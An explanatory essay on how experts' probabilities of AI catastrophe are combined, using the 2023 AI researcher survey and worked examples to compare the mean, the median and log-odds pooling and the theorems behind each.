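# Pooling expert probabilities of AI catastrophe, and what the resulting average represents

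## What gets averaged when people report an expert probability of AI catastrophe?

An aggregate probability of AI catastrophe is one number computed from many people's estimates of how likely AI is to cause human extinction, or something about as bad. Statisticians and philosophers study how to combine several people's probabilities into one, a problem they call opinion pooling. For ordinary events, people can compare methods by waiting to see which one came closest. Nobody can do that for human extinction, so the choice of method has to rest on other grounds. The choice matters because people's answers lie very far apart, and different methods turn the same answers into quite different numbers.

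A person's p(doom) is the probability they state for AI causing human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The exact outcome and deadline vary with who is asking. These estimates drew wide public attention during a week in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. According to PBS, Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on making AI systems act on human goals and values), replied publicly that Coxon was right. *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (Maxwell, 2026) quotes the reply, in which Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans at ">10% within the next decade". Hubinger considered the risk from existing models low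 but worried about what their successors might become.

Reporters then looked for other people's estimates. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) listed several: 99.99% from the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy, around 20% from Elon Musk, 10% to 25% from Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, and 10% to 20% from Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks. Yann LeCun, another pioneer, declined to give a figure and said only that doom was much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Nobody could average these answers as they stand, because Hubinger gave a lower bound, Hinton and Amodei gave ranges, and LeCun gave a comparison. They were also not all talking about the same event. Hubinger meant the death of everyone within ten years, while Amodei's figure was for a catastrophic outcome, which is broader.

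Hinton also told CNN that anyone who gives such a probability is "just making a wild guess" and reporting a gut feeling. He may well be right, but a gut feeling can still be a credence, a person's degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a probability. A credence need not come from a model or a dataset. Someone who would be about as surprised by the catastrophe as by drawing one particular ball from a bag of ten has a credence of about 10%.

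### The survey behind the 5%

In a survey, everyone at least answers the same question. The figure that journalists and researchers most often quote as the field's view comes from the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI, run by the research group AI Impacts. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the answers of 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues. They completed the survey between October 5 and 24, 2023. The paper appeared as a preprint in January 2024 and in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in October 2025, so a citation dated 2025 still refers to answers from 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT launched.

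Each respondent got one of three versions of an extinction question, chosen at random. The most general version asked what probability they put on "future AI advances causing human extinction" or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", with no deadline. The preprint *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that 1,321 people answered this version, with a median of 5%, a mean of 16.2%, and a standard deviation of 23 percentage points. The other two versions had medians of 5% and 10%. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) found that the middle 90% of answers to the general version ran from 0% to 70%, with individual answers as low as 0% and as high as 100%.

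The median answer was 5%, but the field is not clustered around that figure. Grace and colleagues found that 47% of the people who answered this version of the question gave 10% or more. Since at least half gave 5% or less, only about 3% can have answered anything in between. If about forty of the 1,321 respondents had answered 10% instead of 5%, the median would have doubled, but the mean would have risen by less than a fifth of a percentage point.

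Press reports tend to blur the median and the mean. IT Brew (2024) reported that experts had offered "an average estimate of 5%". That figure was the median, but "average" usually means the mean, which was more than three times as high. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* summarized the headlines of January 2024 as variations on the claim that researchers think there is a 5 percent chance of AI wiping out humanity. That wording presents the median of widely scattered answers as researchers' collective view.

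AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, but no results appear to have come out as of early December 2026. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, written by Katja Grace, describes them as "coming soon". Grace gave much the same answer in July 2025 to AlexChalk (2025) in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024*, a forum thread asking for newer data. Researchers still use the old results. Kestin and Soares (2026) did so in March, in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, and Kauk did so in November 2026. Anyone who quotes 5% or 16.2% as what AI researchers believe today is using answers that some of them gave three years ago.

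### Five experts and three pooled numbers

A pooling rule combines several people's probabilities into one. The arithmetic mean, also known as the linear pool, is one such rule, and the median is another. Grace and colleagues used a linear pool elsewhere in the survey to forecast when machines will outperform humans at every task. They asked each respondent for three pairs of a year and a probability, fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points, and averaged the curves. The averaged curve, which they call an aggregate forecast, crosses 50% in 2047. For extinction, they published both a mean and a median without choosing between them.

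A third rule requires converting probabilities to log-odds. The odds of a claim with probability *p* are *p*/(1 − *p*), the chance that it is true divided by the chance that it is false. A probability of 20%, for example, gives odds of 0.2/0.8, or 1 to 4. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. They are zero at a probability of 50%, negative below it and positive above it, and they fall without limit as the probability approaches 0% and rise without limit as it approaches 100%.

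Five hypothetical experts answer the same question about AI catastrophe with 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 70%. Like those in the real survey, their answers have a low median, a much higher mean and a wide spread.

| Expert | Probability | Odds | Log-odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.1% | 1 to 999 | −6.91 |
| B | 1% | 1 to 99 | −4.60 |
| C | 5% | 1 to 19 | −2.94 |
| D | 20% | 1 to 4 | −1.39 |
| E | 70% | 7 to 3 | +0.85 |

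The five probabilities add up to 96.1%, so the mean is 19.2%. Expert E's answer accounts for 14 of those 19.2 percentage points. The median is 5%, which is Expert C's answer.

The logarithmic pool averages the last column instead. For a yes/no question with *n* experts, the pooled odds are the geometric mean of the individual odds:

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p_i}{1-p_i}\right)^{1/n}$$

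Here the five log-odds average −3.00. Undoing the logarithm gives odds of 0.050, or about 1 to 20, which is a probability of 4.8%.

So the panel's view is 19.2% by the mean, 5% by the median or 4.8% by the logarithmic pool. The last two are close only by coincidence, and changing one answer can separate them. Suppose that A's answer changes from one in a thousand to one in a hundred thousand, or 0.001%. The mean moves from 19.22% to 19.20%, and the median stays at 5% because A is still the lowest of the five. The logarithmic pool falls from 4.8% to 1.9%.

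A's probability has changed by only about a tenth of a percentage point, but A's log-odds have changed by 4.6, as much as in a move from 1% to 50%. The logarithmic pool treats those two changes as equally large, while the mean treats the second as about five hundred times larger. The same thing happens at the top of the range. If E's estimate changes from 70% to Yampolskiy's 99.99%, the mean rises to 25.2%, the median again stays the same, and the logarithmic pool rises from 4.8% to 21%.

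It isn't obvious how sensitive a pooling rule should be to differences between very small probabilities. Risks of one in a thousand and one in a hundred thousand are very different to an engineer or an insurer, and a rule that gives nearly the same result for both loses useful information. But most people who type 0.1% into a survey form probably couldn't say why they didn't type 0.001%. Grace suspects in the FAQ that many of the survey's answers of 0% and 1% stand for tiny fractions of a percent, and notes that this is "irrelevant to the median and nearly irrelevant to the mean". That is correct, but it would matter for a logarithmic pool.

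Nobody can compute a logarithmic pool from the survey's raw answers, because they include both 0%, which has log-odds of minus infinity, and 100%, which has log-odds of plus infinity. An analyst would first have to replace these answers with less extreme ones, and the data don't determine which values to use. How much the replacement matters depends on how many people gave such answers. Kauk's range implies that roughly one respondent in twenty, or more, answered 0% or something that rounds to it. If the share were exactly one in twenty, replacing their zeros with 0.001% instead of 0.1% would lower the pooled odds by about a fifth. In the panel of five, where A has a fifth of the weight, the same change lowers them by 60%.

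### What the number might be

The arithmetic doesn't settle what kind of thing the pooled number is. Headlines in January 2024 described it as a credence, something that researchers think. In the panel, however, 5% is only C's credence, and nobody's credence is 19.2% or 4.8%. A pooled number could still be a credence in a looser sense. It might belong to the group as a whole, in the way that a committee can hold a position that few of its members would have written down alone. Or it might be the credence that an outsider should adopt after learning only the five answers.

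Alternatively, the number might measure how strongly the experts' combined knowledge supports the claim that AI will cause a catastrophe. Readers who want to know how worried to be usually hope it does. Grace partly defends this reading in an FAQ, arguing that where no trustworthy model exists, guesses from many fairly well-informed people often beat the unacknowledged guesses of whoever has to make the decision. Grace also concedes that the respondents disagree so widely that they must individually be fairly inaccurate on average, but adds that this leaves open whether their aggregate judgment is any good. The published paper warns more bluntly against treating expert predictions as a reliable guide to objective truth.

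On the most modest reading, the aggregate is a statistic about a sample, like the average height of the people in a room. The survey's mean is a precise statistic of this kind. With 1,321 answers and a standard deviation of 23 points, its standard error is about 0.6 of a point, so another sample of the same size, drawn in the same way, would very likely have had a mean between 15% and 17.5%. In the 2022 survey, only 149 people answered the question, and their mean was 15.7%, with a standard error of about 1.8 points. The estimate became three times as precise in a year, but the researchers came no closer to agreeing, since the standard deviation went from 22.1 points to 23. Grace and colleagues likewise attribute the narrower band in their 2023 timeline forecasts to a larger sample rather than a convergence of opinion. The result also depends on who is sampled. When Kestin and Soares put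 nearly the same question to people who had come to a Harvard talk on AI extinction, adding the assumption that companies go largely unimpeded, the median answer was in the 40–60% range before the talk and in the 60–80% range after it.

A statistic of this kind can be computed from answers that don't express anyone's beliefs. In November 2026, Kauk put the survey's general question, word for word, to 241 language models. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of the models fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, a much narrower spread than among the human researchers. Kauk cautions that "model outputs are not beliefs" and thinks the models are probably repeating an average of what people have written, including published expert polls.

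## What do the mean and the median preserve?

There is one situation in which the mean is more than a statistic about a sample. Suppose that exactly one of the five experts on the panel has the right model of how AI development will go, that nobody knows which one, and that each has a one in five chance of being right. The overall probability of catastrophe is then the mean of their answers, 19.2%. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, give the general formula. If an unknown *Z* settles which of several alternatives applies, the probability of an event *Y* is

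$$P(Y) = \sum_{z} P(Z=z)\,P(Y \mid Z=z)$$

Each term is the chance that an alternative applies, multiplied by the probability of the event if it does.

The chances don't have to be equal. In its general form, the linear pool multiplies each expert's probability by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

$$p = w_1p_1 + w_2p_2 + \dots + w_np_n$$

The weights must be non-negative and sum to one. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, trace the rule to a 1961 paper by the statistician Mervyn Stone, or even to Laplace. Someone who thinks E is as likely to be right as the other four put together would give E a weight of one half and the others an eighth each, for a pooled probability of 38.3%. Someone who is sure that E is wrong and has no preference among the others would give E no weight and the others a quarter each, for 6.5%.

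This mixture reading assumes that one of the experts is right, but they may all be wrong, or each may know something that the others don't. If their evidence is suitably independent, Tammet and colleagues multiply the odds instead of averaging the probabilities. It is also hard to say what it would mean for C to be "right", since neither a catastrophe nor its absence would show that 5% had been the wrong probability.

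Users of the linear pool often don't specify what the weights mean. *Allocating the weights in the linear opinion pool* (Genest and McConway, 1990) reviews several competing interpretations. According to *An interpretation of weights in linear opinion pooling*, philosophers mostly take the weights as given and interpret them as something like trust, which is odd in a theory about beliefs. The paper instead connects them to truth-conduciveness, a notion from Condorcet's jury theorem that concerns how reliably voters judge correctly. An unweighted survey mean gives every respondent equal weight. Under the mixture reading, the 16.2% from the 2023 survey is the probability of catastrophe only if one of the 1,321 respondents has the right model and each is equally likely to be that person.

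### Why three outcomes force a weighted mean

Another argument for the linear pool starts from two conditions on a pooling rule and doesn't depend on anyone's model being right. The first condition, eventwise independence, requires the pooled probability of an event to depend only on the experts' probabilities for that event. Elkin and Pettigrew (2025), in *Opinion Pooling*, illustrate it with a group that has opinions about a coin toss and about whether global temperatures will reach a new record. The group's probability of heads shouldn't depend on what its members think about the climate. The second condition, unanimity preservation, requires the pool to return the experts' shared opinion whenever they agree about everything.

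When there are at least three possible outcomes, linear pools are the only rules that meet both conditions, even though the conditions look mild. Aczél and Wagner published this result in 1980 and McConway in 1981. McConway also showed, as did Wagner in 1982, that a rule that applies the same formula to every event must be linear.

Dietrich and List prove the theorem by showing that the pooling formula must be additive and then applying Cauchy's functional equation. The simplest case has three outcomes, exactly one of which will happen: human extinction, permanent disempowerment without extinction, and neither.

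If every expert assigns an outcome zero probability, the pool must do the same. Unanimity preservation guarantees this when the experts agree about everything else. Eventwise independence extends the guarantee to experts who disagree about other outcomes, because the pooled probability of an outcome depends only on the probabilities they assign to that outcome.

Suppose every expert gives zero to disempowerment. If *x* is the list of their probabilities of extinction, then 1 − *x* is the list of their probabilities of neither, and the pooled probabilities of extinction and neither must sum to one. If the experts instead give 1 − *x* to disempowerment and zero to neither, the pooled probabilities of extinction and disempowerment must sum to one. Pooling 1 − *x* must therefore give the same number for disempowerment as for neither. Repeating the argument with other pairs shows that a single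 formula, *D*, works for all three outcomes.

Next, let the experts give *x* to extinction, *y* to disempowerment and the remainder to neither. The pooled probabilities must again sum to one:

$$D(x) + D(y) + D(1-x-y) = 1$$

If the experts had instead given all of *x* + *y* to extinction and nothing to disempowerment, the requirement would have been

$$D(x+y) + D(1-x-y) = 1$$

Comparing the two lines gives

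$$D(x+y) = D(x) + D(y)$$

This is Cauchy's functional equation. It makes the pooled probability a sum of separate contributions, one from each expert. Doubling an expert's probability doubles that expert's contribution, dividing it by three divides the contribution by three, and the same holds for any other fractional multiple. Because no contribution can be negative, a larger probability never contributes less than a smaller one, which extends this proportionality to multiples that aren't fractions. Each contribution is therefore a constant times the expert's probability. These constants are the weights, and they sum to one because the pool must return 100% for an outcome that everyone considers certain.

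The theorem also requires each expert's weight to be the same for every event, so an organizer who might want to rely on one expert about extinction and another about disempowerment can't do so. Suppose the first expert gives extinction, disempowerment and the third outcome 60%, 20% and 20%, and the second gives them 10%, 70% and 20%. Taking extinction from the first and disempowerment from the second gives a total of 130% before counting the third outcome.

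The argument also needs a continuous scale. Bradley and Wagner (2012), in *Realistic opinion aggregation*, showed that if opinions can take only finitely many values, the only rules that satisfy eventwise independence and a minimal form of unanimity preservation are dictatorial, which means they always return the same expert's answers. The average of permitted values often isn't a permitted value. For example, if only whole percentages are permitted, the mean of 1% and 2% is not. Survey respondents do mostly answer in round numbers, but this doesn't matter as long as the analyst may report 1.5%.

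The strength of the argument depends mostly on eventwise independence. One point in favour of eventwise independence is that it stops organizers from changing a result by changing the list of questions. McConway proved it equivalent to marginalization, the property that adding up the probabilities of detailed outcomes before pooling gives the same result as adding them up afterwards. With a linear pool, a survey can split catastrophe into two kinds or twenty without changing the total, as long as each respondent's answers are consistent.

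Dietrich and List object to this condition because they see no reason why the group's probability for a composite event, such as "snow or wind", should ignore what the experts think about snow and about wind separately. They also object that the condition can prevent a pool from properly using the information behind the experts' opinions. The condition also conflicts with other attractive conditions, and no rule that returns a single probability for each event can satisfy them all.

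### Why the theorem doesn't cover a single yes/no question

The proof depended on moving probability among three outcomes. A question about whether AI will cause a catastrophe has only two, so the pooled probabilities of yes and no just need to sum to one. Many rules meet this requirement. The median does because the experts' median probability of no catastrophe is 100% minus their median probability of catastrophe. The logarithmic pool does because switching from yes to no only reverses the sign of every log-odds. The panel's 19.2%, 5% and 4.8% therefore all come from rules that meet both conditions.

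Some rules that nobody would recommend also meet both conditions. *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized* (Dietrich and List, 2014) includes an example that squares a linear pool for some events and adjusts the formula for their negations so that the two probabilities sum to 100%. Applied to the panel, this rule gives 3.7% for catastrophe and 96.3% for no catastrophe.

The original theorem assumes that if a group pools opinions on two events, it also pools opinions on their combinations, such as "A or B". Dietrich and List drop this assumption because real committees don't work that way. People may want the probability of a blizzard and the probability of a rise in interest rates without caring about the probability that at least one will happen. The number of combinations also grows very quickly, since two logically unrelated events generate 16 events in all, and five generate more than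 four billion. Dietrich and List allow any list of events that includes the negation of each event on it, and work out for which lists the pool must still be linear.

Experts' probabilities for a list of deadlines can be pooled with a non-linear rule such as the median. A catastrophe by 2030 is also a catastrophe by 2040 and by 2050, so each event contains the one before it, and Dietrich and List show that non-linear rules always exist for events nested in this way. If no expert's probability falls from one deadline to the next, the medians don't fall either, so they form a coherent forecast (one that obeys the probability axioms).

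For three risks with no logical connection, such as an AI catastrophe, a nuclear war and an engineered pandemic, whether the pool must be linear depends on which certainties it has to preserve. If it must preserve only those that all the experts state, non-linear rules remain possible. It must be linear if it also has to be compatible with every certainty that is compatible with each expert's answers, even one about a combination of risks that nobody mentioned. Dietrich and List call this stronger condition consensus compatibility and defend it as a precaution, since the experts might privately share such a certainty. They admit that it is less compelling than the ordinary requirement, and it does seem demanding for a condition that protects beliefs nobody has expressed.

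### When new evidence arrives

Two experts put the probability of catastrophe at 1% and 50%. They then learn of evidence that both consider ten times more likely if catastrophe is coming than if it isn't. Bayes' rule multiplies each expert's odds by ten. The first expert's odds rise from 1:99 to 10:99, a probability of 9.2%, and the second's rise from 1:1 to 10:1, a probability of 90.9%. The mean of the new probabilities is 50%.

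Averaging their opinions first gives 25.5%, and multiplying the odds by ten then raises this to 77%. Both calculations use the same opinions and evidence, so the 27-point gap comes entirely from the order of the steps.

A pooling rule is externally Bayesian if, whenever the experts interpret the evidence in the same way, pooling before they update on it gives the same result as pooling afterward. Elkin and Pettigrew cite a 1964 theorem by Albert Madansky showing that a linear pool rarely has this property. With two experts and fixed weights, the two orders give the same result only if one expert has all the weight, the experts agree on how likely the event is given the evidence, or they agree on how likely the evidence was beforehand. Dietrich and List worry that this invites manipulation, because a person who controls the evidence can change the group's opinion by choosing when to release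 it. In the example, anyone who wanted a high number would withhold the evidence until the experts had pooled their answers.

But the linear pool may not be at fault here. The expert at 50% thought the evidence about five times as likely to appear as the expert at 1% did, so its appearance counts in that expert's favour. Elkin and Pettigrew make the same argument about two equally good judges of a horse race who learn which horse won the day before. If one had expected that result and the other hadn't, it seems reasonable to trust the first more from then on. They cite a theorem by Howard Raiffa that gives the exact adjustment. If the group updates its pooled opinion by Bayes' rule, the result is a linear pool of the updated opinions with new weights, each proportional to the expert's old weight times the probability that expert had given to the evidence. For the experts at 1% and 50%, the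 weights go from one half each to 17% and 83% respectively, and the weighted mean of their updated probabilities is 77%.

This fits the mixture reading well. If one of the two models is right, evidence should shift belief toward the model that made it more probable, and 77% is the correct answer. The 50% figure comes from giving both experts equal weight again, as though the evidence had no bearing on which of them to believe. A survey that takes a fresh unweighted mean of the same people's answers every year also resets the weights in this way. It couldn't easily update them, because surveys don't usually ask people how likely they think next year's evidence is.

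### The median as a pooling rule

For an odd number of experts and a single yes/no question, the median is the same whether pooling or updating comes first. Evidence that everyone interprets alike multiplies everyone's odds by the same factor, so the middle expert stays in the middle. If the five experts on the panel receive the tenfold evidence, the median moves with C from 5% to 34% in either order. The mean is 70% if pooling comes first and 42% if updating does.

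People usually choose the median because it resists outliers. Any two of the five experts could answer whatever they liked, and the median would still lie between the lowest and highest answers of the other three. A single expert can move the panel's mean by as much as 20 points. The median also avoids the choice between probabilities and log-odds, since C is in the middle on both scales, and it can be computed even when some answers are 0% or 100%. But it ignores almost everything about the other answers except which side of the middle they fall on. If D and E both came down to 6%, the mean would fall from 19.2% to 3.6%, and the median would remain at 5%.

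With three or more outcomes the median has a worse problem. Three experts give these probabilities:

| | Extinction | Disempowerment without extinction | Neither | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First expert | 60% | 30% | 10% | 100% |
| Second expert | 10% | 60% | 30% | 100% |
| Third expert | 30% | 10% | 60% | 100% |
| Median | 30% | 30% | 30% | 90% |
| Mean | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 100% |

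Each expert's probabilities are coherent, but the medians sum to 90%. Medians can also sum to more than 100%. If each expert gave 45% to two of the outcomes and 10% to the third, with a different outcome getting the 10% each time, all three medians would be 45% and would sum to 135%. The theorem implies that the medians must be incoherent for some set of answers, because the median satisfies eventwise independence and unanimity preservation but isn't linear.

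The medians of the same numbers fail consensus compatibility if the columns stand for an AI catastrophe, a nuclear war and an engineered pandemic. Each expert's three probabilities sum to 100%, so each expert could consistently be certain that exactly one of the three will happen. That certainty is inconsistent with the medians, which don't sum to 100%.

Incoherent medians also make the result depend on how the survey divides its questions. In the table, the experts' probabilities for a catastrophe of either kind are 90%, 70% and 40%, so the median is 70%. A survey that asked about extinction and disempowerment separately and added the two medians would report 60%.

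An analyst can make the medians sum to 100% by dividing each by their total. That gives a third for each outcome, and two thirds for a catastrophe of either kind. But the result for one outcome now depends on the answers about the others, so the rule no longer has eventwise independence. The two-thirds figure also doesn't match the 70% median from asking about catastrophe directly. The mean probability of catastrophe is 66.7% whether the survey asks about catastrophe directly or about each kind separately.

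## What does averaging log-odds preserve?

The logarithmic pool gives the same result whether you update on shared evidence before or after pooling, but the result can change a lot depending on how a survey divides its question. With the mean, dividing catastrophe into kinds doesn't change its total probability, but updating before pooling can give a different result from updating afterwards.

For a yes/no question, the logarithmic pool averages the experts' log-odds. With more outcomes, an analyst takes each outcome ω in turn, raises every expert's probability for it to the power of that expert's weight, and multiplies the results together. The last step is to rescale these products so that they sum to 100%:

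$$p(\omega) = c \, p_1(\omega)^{w_1} \, p_2(\omega)^{w_2} \cdots p_n(\omega)^{w_n}$$

The weights are non-negative and sum to one, as in the linear pool, and *c* does the rescaling. If there are only two outcomes, *c* is the same for both and cancels when one is divided by the other:

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \left(\frac{p_1}{1-p_1}\right)^{w_1} \cdots \left(\frac{p_n}{1-p_n}\right)^{w_n}$$

With equal weights this is the geometric mean of the odds, which gave 4.8% for the panel of five.

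Leaving out *c* gives a different, incoherent rule. The plain geometric mean of the panel's probabilities is 3.7% for catastrophe and 74.2% for no catastrophe, which sum to only 77.9%. Dividing each by that total brings back 4.8% and 95.2%. Someone who reports "the geometric mean" of several probabilities could have used either rule, so it's worth checking which. Pettigrew and Weisberg point out in *Geometric Pooling* that, because of the rescaling, the pool has no definite value until someone lists the outcomes it covers.

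### Why the order stops mattering

Dietrich and List give a short proof that the logarithmic pool is externally Bayesian. Let *L*(ω) be the probability of the evidence if ω is the true outcome, and suppose that all the experts agree on it. By Bayes' rule, each expert's new probability for ω is proportional to the old one times *L*(ω). Pooling the new probabilities gives something proportional to

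$$\prod_i \big(p_i(\omega)L(\omega)\big)^{w_i} = L(\omega)^{w_1+\dots+w_n}\prod_i p_i(\omega)^{w_i} = L(\omega)\prod_i p_i(\omega)^{w_i}$$

Pooling the old probabilities and then updating the result also gives the last expression. Both sets of probabilities sum to one, so if they are proportional they are equal. The second step works only because the weights sum to one. If they summed to two, the pool would count the same evidence twice.

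In the earlier example, two experts put the probability of catastrophe at 1% and 50%, and both consider the new evidence ten times more likely if catastrophe is coming than if it isn't. Their initial odds are 1:99 and 1:1, with a geometric mean of 1:9.95, or a probability of 9.1%. Updating this pooled estimate multiplies the odds by ten, giving 10:9.95, or 50.1%. If the experts update before pooling, their odds become 10:99 and 10:1, and the geometric mean is again 10:9.95. The linear pool gave 77% when pooling came first and 50% when updating came first.

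Dietrich, in *A theory of Bayesian groups*, treats this difference as decisive. He argues that if a group's beliefs ought to follow Bayes' rule, the linear pool's failure to do so is "a death penalty for the averaging rule". That seems too harsh, because the linear pool follows Bayes' rule if its weights shift toward whichever expert expected the evidence more. The logarithmic pool gives the same answer in both orders because its weights stay fixed, so the expert at 50% gains no influence from having expected the evidence more. If an analyst thinks that expert has earned some extra trust and puts the updated weights of 17% and 83% into the logarithmic pool after the evidence arrives, the result is 82%, and the two orders disagree again.

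The proof also assumes that everyone receives the evidence. If only the expert at 1% has seen it, the pool rises from 9.1% to 24%, and it reaches 50.1% only when the other expert sees it too. The result therefore depends on whether experts share what they learn before the analyst pools their answers. Dietrich and List conclude that external Bayesianity suits experts who share their information, and that experts with private information need a rule that multiplies odds instead of averaging them. Dietrich notes that a strict Bayesian would say information is almost never fully shared, since even two people watching the same car arrive see it from slightly different angles.

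### Is it the only rule with this property?

Genest (1984), in *A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups*, proved that the logarithmic pool is the only externally Bayesian rule "under certain regularity conditions". The theorem concerns probability densities, which describe opinions about a continuous quantity such as the date of an event. According to Koliander, El-Laham and colleagues (2022), in *Fusion of Probability Density Functions*, it requires every expert's density to be positive everywhere and the rule to satisfy the likelihood principle. Under this principle, the pooled density at any point depends only on the experts' densities at that point, apart from one constant that rescales the whole curve. For example, the experts' densities for 2060 can affect the pooled density for 2040 only through that constant.

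The likelihood principle is similar to but weaker than eventwise independence, which allows no such rescaling. Without the likelihood principle or a similar condition, other rules are also externally Bayesian. *Characterization of Externally Bayesian Pooling Operators* (Genest, McConway and Schervish, 1986) derives the full set of these rules, which according to Koliander and colleagues has no simple structure. Dietrich and List describe one family in this set, in which the weights depend on the experts' opinions but shared evidence can't change them. On a yes/no question, shared evidence moves everyone's log-odds by the same amount, so the gaps between them stay the same. A rule could therefore give less weight to whoever is furthest from the others on the log-odds scale and still be externally Bayesian.

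The median of an odd number of experts is an extreme case because it puts all the weight on the middle expert. It also satisfies the likelihood principle for a single yes/no question, so Genest's theorem can't be extended to the usual p(doom) question. The theorem does apply to pooled forecasts of when something will happen, but Dietrich and List consider the extra conditions technical and "arguably not independently compelling". They say a fully convincing argument of this kind for the logarithmic pool is still missing.

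### What happens when a question is split

Two experts both put the probability of catastrophe at 20%, but they disagree about what kind of catastrophe it would be.

| | Extinction | Disempowerment without extinction | Neither | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First expert | 10% | 10% | 80% | 100% |
| Second expert | 1% | 19% | 80% | 100% |
| Geometric mean | 3.2% | 13.8% | 80% | 96.9% |
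| Logarithmic pool | 3.3% | 14.2% | 82.5% | 100% |

The pooled probability of a catastrophe of either kind is 17.5%, although both experts said 20%. If the survey had asked about catastrophe without separating the two kinds, the pool would have been 20%. The experts agree about the third column, so its geometric mean is still 80%. They disagree about the first two, so those geometric means are lower than the arithmetic means, and the three columns sum to only 96.9%. Rescaling them to 100% adds most of the missing 3.1% to the third column.

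A sharper disagreement has a bigger effect. If the first expert splits the 20% into 19.9% extinction and 0.1% disempowerment, and the second does the reverse, the pooled probability of catastrophe is only 3.4%. Disagreement about how to split the other 80% raises the result instead. If the survey keeps catastrophe as a single outcome but divides non-catastrophe into fast and slow economic growth, and one expert gives these 70% and 10% while the other gives 10% and 70%, the pooled probability of catastrophe is 27%. An organizer who wanted a particular number could bring the result much closer to it by choosing which part of the question to split.

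Mennen's forum post *Average probabilities, not log odds* makes a similar complaint with three experts and three outcomes, exactly one of which must happen. Each expert gives a different outcome 50% and the other two 25% each. Pooling each outcome as its own yes/no question gives 32.5% for all three, which sums to 97.5%. One commenter replied that the analyst can rescale the three numbers to a third each. Mennen answered that the probability of the first outcome then rises from 32.5% to 33.3% just because the survey also asked about the other two. With this rule, asking about them can only raise it. An analyst who knows beforehand that the answers to further questions can move a probability in only one direction should have adjusted it already.

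There seems to be only one situation in which disagreement about the type of catastrophe should reassure anyone. That situation is also relevant to how the logarithmic pool treats an answer of zero.

### One zero is enough

If any expert with a positive weight, however small, gives an outcome 0%, the logarithmic pool gives it 0% too, because one zero makes the product zero. One respondent among a thousand could therefore overrule everyone else. On a yes/no question, an answer of 100% likewise forces the pool to 100%, unless someone else answers 0%, in which case the pool is undefined.

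A very small answer from one expert nearly overrides the others. If Expert A had answered one in a trillion instead of 0.1%, the pooled probability would have been 0.08%, compared with 11.7% for the other four experts alone.

*Support for Geometric Pooling* (Baccelli and Stewart, 2020) acknowledges that the literature usually counts this veto as a major defect, but describes conditions under which it is exactly right. Suppose two experts start with the same opinion: one sixth for extinction, one sixth for disempowerment without extinction, and two thirds for neither. One then finds conclusive evidence against disempowerment, and the other finds conclusive evidence against extinction. After updating, each gives catastrophe 20%, all of it on the kind the other has ruled out. Together, their evidence rules out both kinds. The logarithmic pool gives catastrophe 0%, which is correct, while the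 mean gives 20%.

Baccelli and Stewart prove that averaging log-odds gives the probabilities a single person would hold after seeing all the experts' evidence, whenever three conditions hold. The experts must start from the same probabilities, each must learn something true that rules out some of the outcomes, and each must then report a full set of probabilities. If any expert has ruled an outcome out, its pooled probability is zero. Each expert has only scaled up the original probabilities of the remaining outcomes, so the pool keeps those outcomes in their original proportions. The linear pool gives the same result only if all the experts have learned the same thing.

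Pettigrew and Weisberg aren't persuaded that this supports the logarithmic pool in particular. The result depends mainly on how the pool handles zeros, and other rules handle them in the same way, including one based on the harmonic mean and another that ignores everything in the second expert's answers except which of them are zero. They also observe that an expert who reports a full set of probabilities has already revealed the evidence, since the zeros show what it ruled out, so it would be easier just to ask for the evidence.

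When the evidence is less conclusive, Pettigrew and Weisberg find that the logarithmic pool averages people's evidence instead of adding it up. Two people with the same starting opinion want to know how biased a coin is. One sees 70 heads in 100 tosses, and the other sees 30 heads in a different 100. The logarithmic pool of their opinions about the bias is the opinion of someone who saw 50 heads in 100 tosses. Between them they saw 100 heads in 200 tosses, so the pool has the right proportion but reflects only half of the evidence. The linear pool does worse, producing a curve with two humps, near 30% and 70%, even though the combined data point to 50%.

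None of this solves the problem of zeros in survey responses. Dietrich argues that everyone should give the true outcome a positive probability, because nobody should have grounds for ruling it out entirely. That is reasonable to ask of ideal reasoners, but a respondent who types 0% has often just rounded down, whereas Baccelli and Stewart's theorem requires the zero to report a fact.

### Confident insiders and unknown coins

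People who average log-odds often defend the practice with the example of a confident insider. Suppose an outsider who knows little about a subject puts a risk at 10%, and an insider who has studied it puts the risk at 0.1%. The mean of the two probabilities is 5.05%. If the insider had said 0.001%, the mean would have been 5.00%, so averaging the probabilities loses nearly all the information in the insider's precision. Averaging the log-odds gives 1.0% in the first case and 0.1% in the second.

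Mennen's post grants that this has some intuitive force, but denies that an extreme probability has to come from strong evidence. Suppose two experts give probabilities for the exact sequence that 20 coin tosses will produce. The first thinks the coin is fair and gives every sequence a probability of about one in a million. The second gives one particular sequence 10%. Only the second expert claims to know something remarkable, but averaging their log-odds would lower the probability of that sequence to about 0.03% because of the first expert's ignorance. The insider example also assumes that the analyst knows who the insider is, in which case the analyst should give the insider more weight under either rule.

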